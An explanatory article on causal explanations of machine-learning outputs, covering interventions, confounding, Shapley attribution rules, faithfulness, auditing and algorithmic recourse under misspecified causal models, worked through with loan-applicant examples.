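# Causal explanations of machine-learning model outputs in deployed systems: evidence, pitfalls and auditing practice

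## What does it mean to say that something caused a model's output?

A causal explanation of a machine-learning model's output is a claim about what made the model produce that output rather than another. Lenders, hospitals, courts, employers and advertisers use such models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them, and those people often ask why. For example, someone may tell a rejected loan applicant that her savings were too low. That answer can be true in one sense and false in another, because "why" has several meanings here and each requires different evidence.

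*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) describes a machine-learning model as a system that takes values for certain variables and returns an output. Each input variable, such as an applicant's income or one pixel of a photograph, is called a feature. To train a model, engineers run a learning algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded results for a large set of past cases. For a lender, these cases are old loans, with records of who repaid. A deployed system is a trained model in use on real cases, together with everything around it, such as the software that gathers the features and the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. Many trained models are opaque, meaning that even their builders cannot tell from the internal numbers why a given case got a given output.

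### One applicant as a causal model

Suppose an applicant, Maria, earns 30,000 a year and has 5,000 in savings. The lender's model divides income by five, adds savings, and approves anyone who reaches 13,500. Maria scores 11,000, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models have many more features and much more complicated arithmetic, but this one is enough to define the terms.

A causal model describes what affects what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as a set of variables plus equations that give each variable's value from its immediate causes. Its graph has an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. In Maria's case, income and savings both have arrows into the score, and income also has an arrow into savings, since people who earn more tend to save more. Suppose that savings = one tenth of income + everything else about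 Maria's finances.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with that value, which researchers write as, for example, do(income = 40,000). The change affects other variables only forward along the arrows. If an aunt adds to Maria's savings, Maria's score rises, but her salary does not change.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. We calculate it in three steps. First, we use the known facts to work out the unknown part. Maria has savings of 5,000 on an income of 30,000, so "everything else" comes to 2,000. Second, we intervene to set her income to 40,000. Third, we recompute the outcome. Her savings become 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000, her score becomes 8,000 + 6,000 = 14,000, and the lender approves. Without the first step, we would be calculating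 the result for an average earner of 40,000, not for Maria.

If someone instead types 40,000 into the income field of Maria's application and leaves the savings field alone, the score is 8,000 + 5,000 = 13,000, and the lender still refuses. Both calculations are correct, but this one is about editing the form, while the earlier one is about a change in Maria's life.

### Observing and intervening

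Maria applies to another lender, whose model uses only whether the applicant recently took a cash advance on a credit card. Maria took one after losing her job. Job loss is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things correlated though neither affects the other. It leads people both to take cash advances and to default on loans.

The following example about borrowers uses figures from a case about bananas and migraines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Of 1,000 borrowers, 200 have lost a job. Of those 200, nine in ten take a cash advance and nine in ten default. Among the other 800, one in ten takes an advance and one in ten defaults. Within each group, taking an advance makes no difference to whether a borrower defaults.

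| Borrowers | Took an advance | Of these, defaulted | Took none | Of these, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job (200) | 180 | 162 | 20 | 18 |
| Kept a job (800) | 80 | 8 | 720 | 72 |
| All (1,000) | 260 | 170 (65%) | 740 | 90 (12%) |

The observed default rate among these borrowers is 65% with an advance and 12% without. Suppose a regulator bans cash advances. The 200 people without a job still have no pay, so 180 of them default, as do 80 of the other 800, for an overall rate of 26%. Forcing an advance on everyone would also leave the rate at 26%, so P(default | do(advance)) is 0.26, while the observed P(default | advance) is about 0.65.

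A model trained on these records, which have no column for job loss, would predict well by outputting 0.65 for applicants with an advance and 0.12 for those without. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.30, it refuses Maria, but it would approve her if the advance field were changed to "no". So the advance caused the model's output, even though it didn't cause anyone to default.

Confounding of this sort has occurred in medicine. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, so doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. The training records reflected the benefit of that care, so the low score would be badly wrong in a hospital that did not send them there routinely.

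### Four questions in one

When Maria asks why the bank refused her, she could be asking any of the following:

- Which inputs did the model respond to? (The cash-advance field.)
- Which facts in the world produced those inputs? (She lost her job and needed money.)
- Which internal parts of the model carried the result from input to output?
- Which training examples taught the model to respond this way? (Earlier borrowers who took advances and then defaulted.)

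Three of these each have their own family of methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by whether they score input features, internal components or training data. In all three families, an attribution divides one output among its possible causes, usually by giving each cause a number. Shapley values, a widely used kind of attribution, average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added.

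The answer to the question about facts in the world lies outside the model. Watson imagines a patient, Jack, to whom a diagnostic model assigns a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know what in the model led to this output, or what in his body accounts for the disease, and a perfect answer to one question can be useless for the other. Similarly, Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, treats the question of why most of a lender's successful applicants are male as one about the world's causal model, not the lender's software.

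Only the question about inputs has a test that is both easy and exact. The tester changes one input, leaves the others alone, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Because the tester sets every input, no hidden common cause can interfere. The tester can also observe the counterfactual, which is impossible for events in a person's life. Watson attaches three conditions: the model must not be retraining between runs, it must not involve random sampling, and the tester must be able to query it at little or no cost. Many credit models plausibly meet the first two. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random fails the second, so testers have to compare averages over many runs.

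Even where the conditions hold, the test is exact only for the change that the tester made. People usually want explanations in terms such as "a shadow on the lung" rather than pixels, and *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) shows that using such terms reintroduces confounding. A disease can produce several findings on an X-ray at once. One finding may affect the pixels that influence the model's output while another only occurs alongside it, and both will correlate with the output. The person who lists the findings also can't be sure that the list includes everything important, such as the lighting of the image.

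Nobody can run the same case twice in the world. Maria either lost her job or kept it. A randomised trial can estimate an average effect over many people, but not the effect on one person. The Stanford entry on causal models gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Suppose 11% of exposed people like him develop the disease, against 6% of unexposed people. The probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without the exposure could still be anything from 0.45 to 1. It is 0.45 if exposure only ever adds cases, and higher if exposure also protects some people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Larger samples would not narrow this range; that requires further assumptions about the causal equations.

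Karimi goes further, arguing that complete, accurate answers to questions about data, models and decisions require the true causal model, though he concedes that hardly anyone has it in practice. His proof assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of those questions, so much of the conclusion is already in the premise. The proof also allows that a flawed causal model could answer a particular question correctly.

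A model's developer can inspect all of its internal parts. Engineers can record each intermediate number, overwrite it and see how the output changes. But a large network has billions of these numbers, as Karimi points out, and no human can follow an explanation that long. Researchers therefore group the numbers into larger units with names people understand, which makes the explanation approximate. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If overwriting one layer's activity makes the model refuse, the experiment supports the claim that this edit changes refusals on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit would work on new prompts.

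In principle, we can also test exactly whether a training example affected Maria's result, by deleting that past loan, retraining the model and seeing whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes one full training run per example. Examples also interact, so deleting either of two similar loans alone may change nothing while deleting both changes the result. A complete test would therefore have to cover every combination of examples, and a set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets. Practical methods estimate the effect of retraining without doing it.

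### Causes as difference-makers

All these tests assume that a cause makes a difference to its effect. This version of the idea owes most to the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this view, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). Watson applies Woodward's conditions for an explanation to model outputs. The explanation must be at least roughly accurate. Setting the cause to its actual value must give the actual output, and setting it to some other value must give a different output, which the explanation correctly predicts. At the first lender, Maria's savings count as a cause because 5,000 yields a refusal and 7,500 would have yielded an approval.

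But her income was also a cause, since an income of 42,500 would have changed the output too. "Your savings were too low" is therefore true but incomplete, which Baron calls partial causal understanding. Full understanding means identifying every cause of the output without misidentifying any.

This account is appealing partly because it handles cases where association alone misleads. Sani and colleagues cite the example of a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse. Correlation is symmetric, but intervening on the shadow's length would not change the flagpole's height. The account is also practical, because its definition describes an experiment to run, and models are unusually easy to experiment on.

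Other philosophers, called mechanists, hold that an explanation must describe the parts and steps that produce a result. A drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Similarly, changing a model's inputs can show that they affect its output without showing how, which is one reason to examine the model's internals. But mechanists still need an account of what it means for one part to affect another, and several use Woodward's.

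### Faithfulness, audits and unstated targets

How accurately an explanation represents what the model does with a given input is usually called its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will act on it. Even a faithful explanation is seldom enough by itself. For example, a loan applicant may be told, correctly, that the model would have approved her if she were ten years older, but she can do nothing with that information.

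An audit is a structured check of a system, or of its explanations, by someone other than the team that built it. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires a systematic, evidence-based process and a qualified examiner, and uses the looser term "assessment" for everything else. The auditor may work for the same company, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. In practice, the term "audit" is used more loosely. Most of the AI audits covered by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work, had no external, independent auditor. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs, but the company withholds the internals as intellectual property.

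Nobody can check an explanation until its author has said what it explains. Watson complains that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but hardly anyone specifies whether they should be faithful to the model or to the world it describes. Joshi and colleagues find the same vagueness in claims about the internals of language models.

For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, although 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They checked just 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the percentages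 are rough, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for that to matter much. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, eight of whom had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Moshkovitz and colleagues single out counterfactual explanations for praise. These methods look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, which is a precise enough target for someone else to check.

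## How is one decision divided among the input features?

An attribution begins with a comparison. Suppose the average applicant to Maria's first lender earns 40,000 and has 6,000 in savings, for an average score of 14,000. Maria scored 11,000, which leaves a shortfall of 3,000 to divide between her income and her savings. We can start from the average applicant and swap in Maria's values one at a time. Her income lowers the score by 2,000, and her savings lower it by another 1,000. The order of the swaps makes no difference here because this lender's model only adds up its inputs, but it matters in most models, where the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

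### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined. His solution is to try every order and average the results. For a model with n features, let v(S) be the output when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

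where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once we know S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the whole amount, which for a model is the gap between this output and the average output. Two features that always add the same amount get the same share. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's shares add too. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. SHAP software avoids going through every set by sampling them or, for models built from decision trees, by using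 the structure of the trees.

All four properties concern v, but a lender's model doesn't define v. The model takes only complete application forms, so it has no output for a form that gives income but leaves savings blank. Someone has to choose a rule for what that output would be. Researchers call this rule, v, the value function, and changing it can completely change the attribution.

### Three rules for a missing feature

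Write f for the model, x for the case we are explaining and X for a randomly drawn person.

- **Marginal rule:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. We keep the known values, fill the gaps with values from random people, and average the outputs.
- **Conditional rule:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. We fill the gaps only from people who share the known values.
- **Causal rule:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. We set the known features by intervention and fill the gaps with whatever the causal model then produces.

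Many papers confusingly call the marginal rule "interventional", although the causal rule also uses interventions. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) clear this up in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* by treating the marginal rule as a special case of the causal rule, in which no input affects any other.

The rules give different answers for the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which never uses x2. Suppose the two features are always equal in the population, with both at 1 for half of the people and 0 for the rest. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5.

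Under every rule, v is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when x1 alone or both features are known. Only v(x2 alone) depends on the rule.

Under the marginal rule, we fill in x1 with the value from a random person, so v(x2 alone) = 0.5. Feature x1 then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its average contribution is 0.5. Feature x2 adds nothing in either order, so the attribution is (0.5, 0).

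Under the conditional rule, we fill in x1 from people who have x2 = 1. They all have x1 = 1, so v(x2 alone) = 1. Each feature now adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so the attribution is (0.25, 0.25).

Under the causal rule, the answer depends on why the two features match. Suppose x2 records whether someone has a job and x1 whether wages arrive in their bank account. Giving someone a job starts the wages, so do(x2 = 1) makes x1 equal to 1, v(x2 alone) is 1, and the attribution is (0.25, 0.25). If x1 is instead the job and x2 the wages, v(x2 alone) stays at 0.5 because paying money into someone's account does not give them a job, and the attribution is (0.5, 0). The attribution is also (0.5, 0) if a third variable causes both features.

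| Rule | v(x2 alone) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, x2 causes x1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, x1 causes x2 or both share a cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The lender's records would look identical in all of these cases, so we can't learn which causal row applies by collecting more data on x1 and x2. An analyst who picks the wrong causal graph gets the wrong attribution.

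### The argument over which rule is right

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the conditional rule, which is hard to compute, so they used the marginal rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the marginal rule was the correct one.

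Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the model's inputs, just as editing Maria's form differs from changing her life. Editing one input breaks its link with the others, which keep their usual distribution. So to find the effect of setting some inputs, we average the model's output over the remaining inputs without conditioning on the ones we set, which is the marginal rule. This requires no causal graph of the applicant's life, only that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. The two-feature model above is their example, and they regard the conditional rule's 0.25 for x2 as a plain error, since the software never uses x2.

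This argument seems right when the question is which inputs the model responded to, to the extent that its response to odd combinations of inputs matters. But people also use attributions to learn about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of rule should depend on the use, and ran an experiment for each.

The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. Then they set the features to their average values one at a time, up to ten, to see how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test favors that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the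 change the test measures. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale they used. The experiment also changed only the model's inputs, not the applicants' circumstances, so it doesn't show that real applicants could lower their risk this way.

For the second experiment, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests would want that, but the conditional rule finds correlates, not causes, and in this simulation every real cause was among the measured genes. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal attributions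 spread credit over correlated genes when the model itself spread weight over them, so the marginal ranking's poorer recovery was partly due to the Lasso.

Giving credit to unused features can be useful or misleading. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, the conditional rule gave it credit and the other features' shares shrank. An auditor could use the same effect to spot a model that relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic such as race. But a reader who took the credit literally would wrongly believe that body mass index was an input to the model.

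#### Faults on both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think that neither rule works well in general. They object that the conditional rule's attributions depend on how we list the features. Suppose a model approves people who have both a job and a clean credit record. Half of applicants have a job and, independently, half have a clean record. Our applicant has both. The average output is 0.25, so there is 0.75 to divide, and each feature gets 0.375. Now add a second column that duplicates the credit record. No decision changes, but by Kumar and colleagues' formulas the job now gets 0.417 and each copy of the record gets 0.167. The two copies together get 0.333, down from 0.375 for the single column. Two auditors could therefore get different attributions for the same decision because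 one of them included a redundant column.

The marginal rule has a different fault in that it feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur. If a dataset contains x1, x2 and their product x3, then replacing one person's x3 with someone else's produces an input in which x3 is not the product of x1 and x2. No such input appeared in training, so the model's output may be meaningless, but the rule still includes it in the average.

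In the two-feature example, x1 and x2 are always equal, so the models f = x1 and f = x2 give the same output for every real person. Yet the marginal rule gives (0.5, 0) for the first and (0, 0.5) for the second. The whole difference comes from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which nobody has. The two models are different programs, as Janzing and colleagues could reply, but a lender training on such data would end up with one or the other more or less by accident. Kumar and colleagues also point to an attack in which an engineer builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against impossible ones, so that its attributions don't reveal the discrimination.

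Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the intervention but averages only over inputs that a separate classifier judges realistic. This leaves much less room for manipulation, but it does not resolve the dilemma when features are perfectly correlated. In the two-feature example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, so v(x2 alone) becomes 1 and the unused feature is again credited with 0.25.

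### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues reject Janzing and colleagues' separation between real features and model inputs. They want the explanation to reflect how features affect one another in the world, so they use the causal rule. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. The marginal rule gives the same explanation for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. The causal rule gives winter a negative share, because winter days are usually cold, and gives the temperature a larger positive share, because 13 degrees is warm for the time of year.

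Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when we set the feature and leave the distribution of the unknown features unchanged. The indirect effect is the further change in output when that distribution changes as a result. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

In the causal model for Maria's case, savings of 5,000 are normal for her income. If we set her income first, her expected savings drop to 5,000 and the score falls by the full 3,000. Setting her savings to their actual value then changes nothing. If we set her savings first, they take off 1,000 and income takes off 2,000. Averaging the two orders gives income −2,500 and savings −500, compared with −2,000 and −1,000 under the marginal rule. Income's direct effect accounts for 2,000 of the 2,500, and its effect through savings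 accounts for the other 500.

One could argue that only the order with income first should count, because income comes before savings in life. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use only the orders in which causes precede their effects. Combined with the causal rule, they assign all 3,000 to Maria's income. This suits people who want to attribute a decision to its root cause, but the result can depend on a causal arrow with no effect. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features, x1 and x2, is 1. For an output of 1, each feature gets 0.25. If we add an arrow of zero strength from x1 to x2, x1's share falls to 0 and x2's rises to 0.5.

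The causal rule also has a drawback because it can credit a feature the software never reads, such as the season in the bicycle example. That helps someone who wants to know why rentals look low this week, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know what data the software uses.

### A curve instead of a number

A feature's share of one decision doesn't show what the machine-learning model would output at other values of that feature. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen plot the model's average output across people for a range of values of a chosen feature. For each person and each value, they use a causal model to work out how that person's other features would change, then run the machine-learning model on the result.

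They call this the total dependence. Holding the other features at their recorded values instead gives the direct dependence, which they prove is identical to the partial dependence plot, a standard tool in the field. In the previous section, Maria had two scores at an income of 40,000. The score of 14,000, calculated with her savings responding to the change in income, is a point on her total dependence curve, and the score of 13,000, calculated with her savings fixed, is a point on her direct dependence curve.

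The curves can slope in opposite directions. In Loftus and colleagues' simulation of graduates' starting salaries, parental income lowers salaries directly but raises them indirectly by increasing school funding. Salaries mostly rise with parental income when funding responds to it, and fall when funding is held fixed. The researchers also trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the simulated data. The forest's direct dependence on parental income sloped upward where the true direct effect sloped downward, so an accurate plot of the forest would have misrepresented the true effect.

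Someone other than the model's builder can draw the plot. A regulator with only black-box access could supply its own causal model and plot how the output depends on a variable, such as sex, that is not an input but affects some of the inputs. Partial dependence plots leave out these indirect effects and may hide discrimination that occurs through them.

### Readings that no attribution supports by itself

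Sarpong and Commey list three claims that they say have appeared in published applied work and that no standard attribution supports without strong further assumptions:

- Feature i caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising feature i by one unit would change the prediction by φᵢ.
- Feature i matters more than feature j for the underlying phenomenon.

Maria's marginal attributions, −2,000 for income and −1,000 for savings, show why the first two claims fail. She needs a score of 13,500. Typing the average savings into her form gives 12,000, and typing the average income gives 13,000, so neither change alone would get her the loan, but both together would. A negative share therefore doesn't mean that correcting that feature would reverse the decision. The −2,000 also isn't the effect of one unit of income, since one more unit adds only 0.2 to her score. The third claim fails for the same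 reason the random forest did.

Janzing and colleagues showed that marginal Shapley values average the results of real interventions on the model's inputs, so Sarpong and Commey go slightly too far when they describe attributions in general as associations. The problem is that these values average many interventions, while readers usually have one particular change in mind.

The comparison point matters as much as the rule. For f = x1 × x2 and the case (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate equal shares if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), x2 gets everything, because only x2 differs. Both answers are correct. They therefore propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions:

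1. The model and the exact output being explained
2. What counts as a feature
3. The baseline
4. The value function
5. How the software sampled or ordered the features
6. Which mathematical properties hold
7. The approximation error and random seeds
8. Whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model's weights or training labels
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
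10. Known failure modes that apply

Their sample entry, for a credit model with 14 features, records that the analyst used the marginal rule with 1,000 reference cases. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the attribution understates their joint effect. The entry is short enough for any lender to produce. The checklist is only a proposal, and it has no item for a causal graph, which anyone using the causal rule would have to add.

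### Attributing to causes in the world

Two methods from 2026 leave the model's use of its inputs aside and look for causes in the process that produced the outcome.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, ask how much an intervention on each feature would change the real outcome Y. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and aim to estimate E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)], divided by the standard deviation of Y. A table of past cases does not normally show this effect. They generate huge numbers of artificial tables from causal models they wrote themselves, so they know the true effects, and train a neural network to predict those effects from the table alone.

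FADO's results differ from SHAP's as expected. If a feature is a consequence of the outcome, SHAP ranks it highly because it predicts well, while FADO estimates its effect as near zero. If a feature acts only through another feature, SHAP gives it little weight, but FADO detects its effect. On new artificial tables with five features, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects in the most favourable settings. The correlation fell to 0.83 with hidden confounders and to 0.79 for linear models with normally distributed noise, where the direction of causation can't be determined from the data. SHAP's correlations were between 0.48 and 0.64. However, SHAP isn't designed to estimate these effects, and the test tables came from the same families as the training tables.

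FADO performed less well on real data. Flaxman and colleagues took a marketing experiment that had randomly sent customers an e-mail or not, and added a column containing the outcome plus some noise. SHAP ranked this leaked column first. FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, although the true effect was zero, and estimated an effect of about zero for the e-mail itself. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that FADO's effect sizes are unreliable. A more basic limit is that FADO does not use the lender's model, so at Maria's second lender, even a perfect version would give no weight to the cash advance that led to her refusal.

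Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, try to explain individual decisions. They imagine a bank that refuses all women and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have refused her anyway because she is a woman. Neither change alone would have reversed the decision, so a simple counterfactual test finds no cause, even though the bank refused her for being a woman.

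Philosophers who study actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, handle such cases by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed but make her a man, she gets the loan. Her credit makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues turn this test into a score called probabilistic causal impact. They repeatedly draw a set of features to change and a set of facts to hold fixed, then run a causal model twice, once with the features' actual values and once with alternatives. The score reflects how often the actual values lead to refusal and the alternatives to approval.

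They apply it to a version of the bank that sometimes departs from its policy. When they hold no facts fixed, Alice's credit gets a score of 0.240 and her gender 0.210. When they allow the result of the credit check to be held fixed, gender rises to 0.263 and credit falls to 0.199. They had specified in advance that gender should rank first, so the example shows that the method can produce this ranking when the analyst chooses the right facts to hold fixed, but not how to choose those facts for a bank whose policy is unknown.

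The method also needs a fitted causal model of the whole process. Urbaniak and colleagues tested it on a deployed model that values houses and was trained on millions of data points. They drew the causal graph by hand with experts, then added arrows where the data contradicted it. Even a simplified version for New York had 25 variables and 99 arrows. SHAP concentrated the credit on a few variables close to the price, while their method spread it over causes further back. Nobody knows the true attributions for this model, so the test shows only that the calculation is feasible at that scale.

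## What goes wrong when the causal model is only approximate?

Several of the methods above need a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, and hardly anyone has an accurate one. A causal model that doesn't match the real causal relations is called misspecified. The effects of misspecification are easiest to see in recourse, the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, because the person can take those actions and see whether they work.

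Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income to twice their savings, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. Daniel has an income of 60 and savings of 10, so he scores 80 and needs 20 more points. The lender's analyst believes that each extra unit of income adds 0.25 to savings, which would make it worth 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 points. A raise of 20 / 1.5 = 13.3 would then be enough. Daniel finds a job that pays 13.3 more and applies again. But each extra unit of income actually adds only 0.1 to savings, so it is worth 1.2 points. The raise adds 16 points, Daniel scores 96, and the lender refuses him again. He needed a raise of 20 / 1.2 = 16.7 to reach 100.

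The analyst knew the lender's formula exactly. Her only mistake was in the equation that links income to savings.

### Four kinds of error

She could also have drawn the wrong arrows. If she leaves out the arrow from income to savings, she will tell Daniel to earn 20 more. If income raises savings, he will get the loan, though with more effort than he needed. But if the better job is in a more expensive city and each extra unit of income lowers his savings by 0.1, a raise of 20 adds just 16 points, too few for the loan. A causal model with no arrow and no common cause implies that income and savings are uncorrelated, so she can find this mistake by checking whether they are correlated in the lender's records.

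A reversed arrow is harder to find. Suppose savings raise income, for example by paying for training, and income has no effect on savings. Raising income by 13.3 then adds only 13.3 points. Data on two variables can often fit either direction. More variables can help, because some directions affect which variables are correlated. An experiment that raised some people's pay would settle the question.

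A hidden confounder has the same effect on Daniel. If family wealth raises both income and savings, the two will be correlated, but a raise will not add to his savings. Records sometimes expose a hidden confounder, but often they fit a confounder and a direct effect equally well.

In Daniel's case, the graph was correct but an equation was wrong. With enough records and no hidden confounder, the analyst could have estimated the average effect of income on savings properly, but she still could not have been sure of the effect on Daniel.

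Finally, the variables can be too coarse. A rise in "income" can come from a promotion or a second job, and the second job may bring childcare costs that use up the extra money. The figure of 0.25 would then be an average over several kinds of raise, and Daniel's may not match any of them. If the records contain only total income, no analysis of them will reveal these differences, so someone has to collect more detailed records.

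### Why data cannot guarantee recourse

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that in general nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they have and of whatever kind. The proof uses two causal models with the same graph. In both, X1 is 0 or 1 on a coin toss, and X2 either copies X1 or is 0, on another toss. A hidden number U, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K, then helps to determine X3:

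- If X1 and X2 differ, X3 is 0 when U is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- If X1 and X2 match, X3 is U in model A and K − U in model B.

U and K − U have the same distribution, so the two models produce the same data, even in randomised experiments, and no dataset can show which is right. For a person with X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0, U must be 0, because X1 and X2 differ and X3 is 0. If X1 had been 0, X2 would also have been 0, and X3 would have been 0 in model A but K in model B. If a lender approves people with a high X3, changing X1 to 0 would get this person the loan in model B but not in model A.

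The proof excludes actions that affect no other feature. For example, advising Daniel to add 10 to his savings would work whatever effect income has. But even the true equations are sometimes not enough. If the person had X3 = 1 instead, U could be anything from 1 to K, so nobody could say exactly what X3 would have been.

The two models are contrived and the result is about guarantees, so it does not imply that most advice fails. Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to find advice that will probably work, but both assume that the causal graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders.

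One method assumes that each variable is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the functions that fit the data, using a technique called a Gaussian process, and so produces a range of possible outcomes for the applicant. It then picks the cheapest action for which

E[h] − γ × SD[h] ≥ 0.5

where h is the output of the lender's model after the action, SD is its standard deviation and γ sets the level of caution. If the plausible values for Daniel's savings effect went down to 0.1, a cautious analyst would recommend a raise of 16.7.

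The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot change. It does not predict the applicant's own response, and its advice tends to take more effort to follow because it has to suit a whole group.

Karimi and colleagues tested both on simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income and savings. The table gives the share of applicants whom the lender's model would approve after they followed the advice. Cost, given for the logistic regression lender, is the size of the recommended change as a percentage of the feature's range.

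| How the analyst modelled the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| One best-fitting curve for each | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible functions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |

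The straight-line advice failed 81% of applicants in the worst case, yet it required almost as much change as the correct advice. The smallest change predicted to work only just reaches the cut-off, so a small error in the equations can leave an applicant on the wrong side of it. Adding a modest safety margin removed nearly all of the failures here, but the analyst had the right causal graph, which is a large advantage.

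### When there may be a hidden confounder

von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, allow for hidden confounders and calculate the best and worst results that the data permit. Their method works only for variables with a limited number of values.

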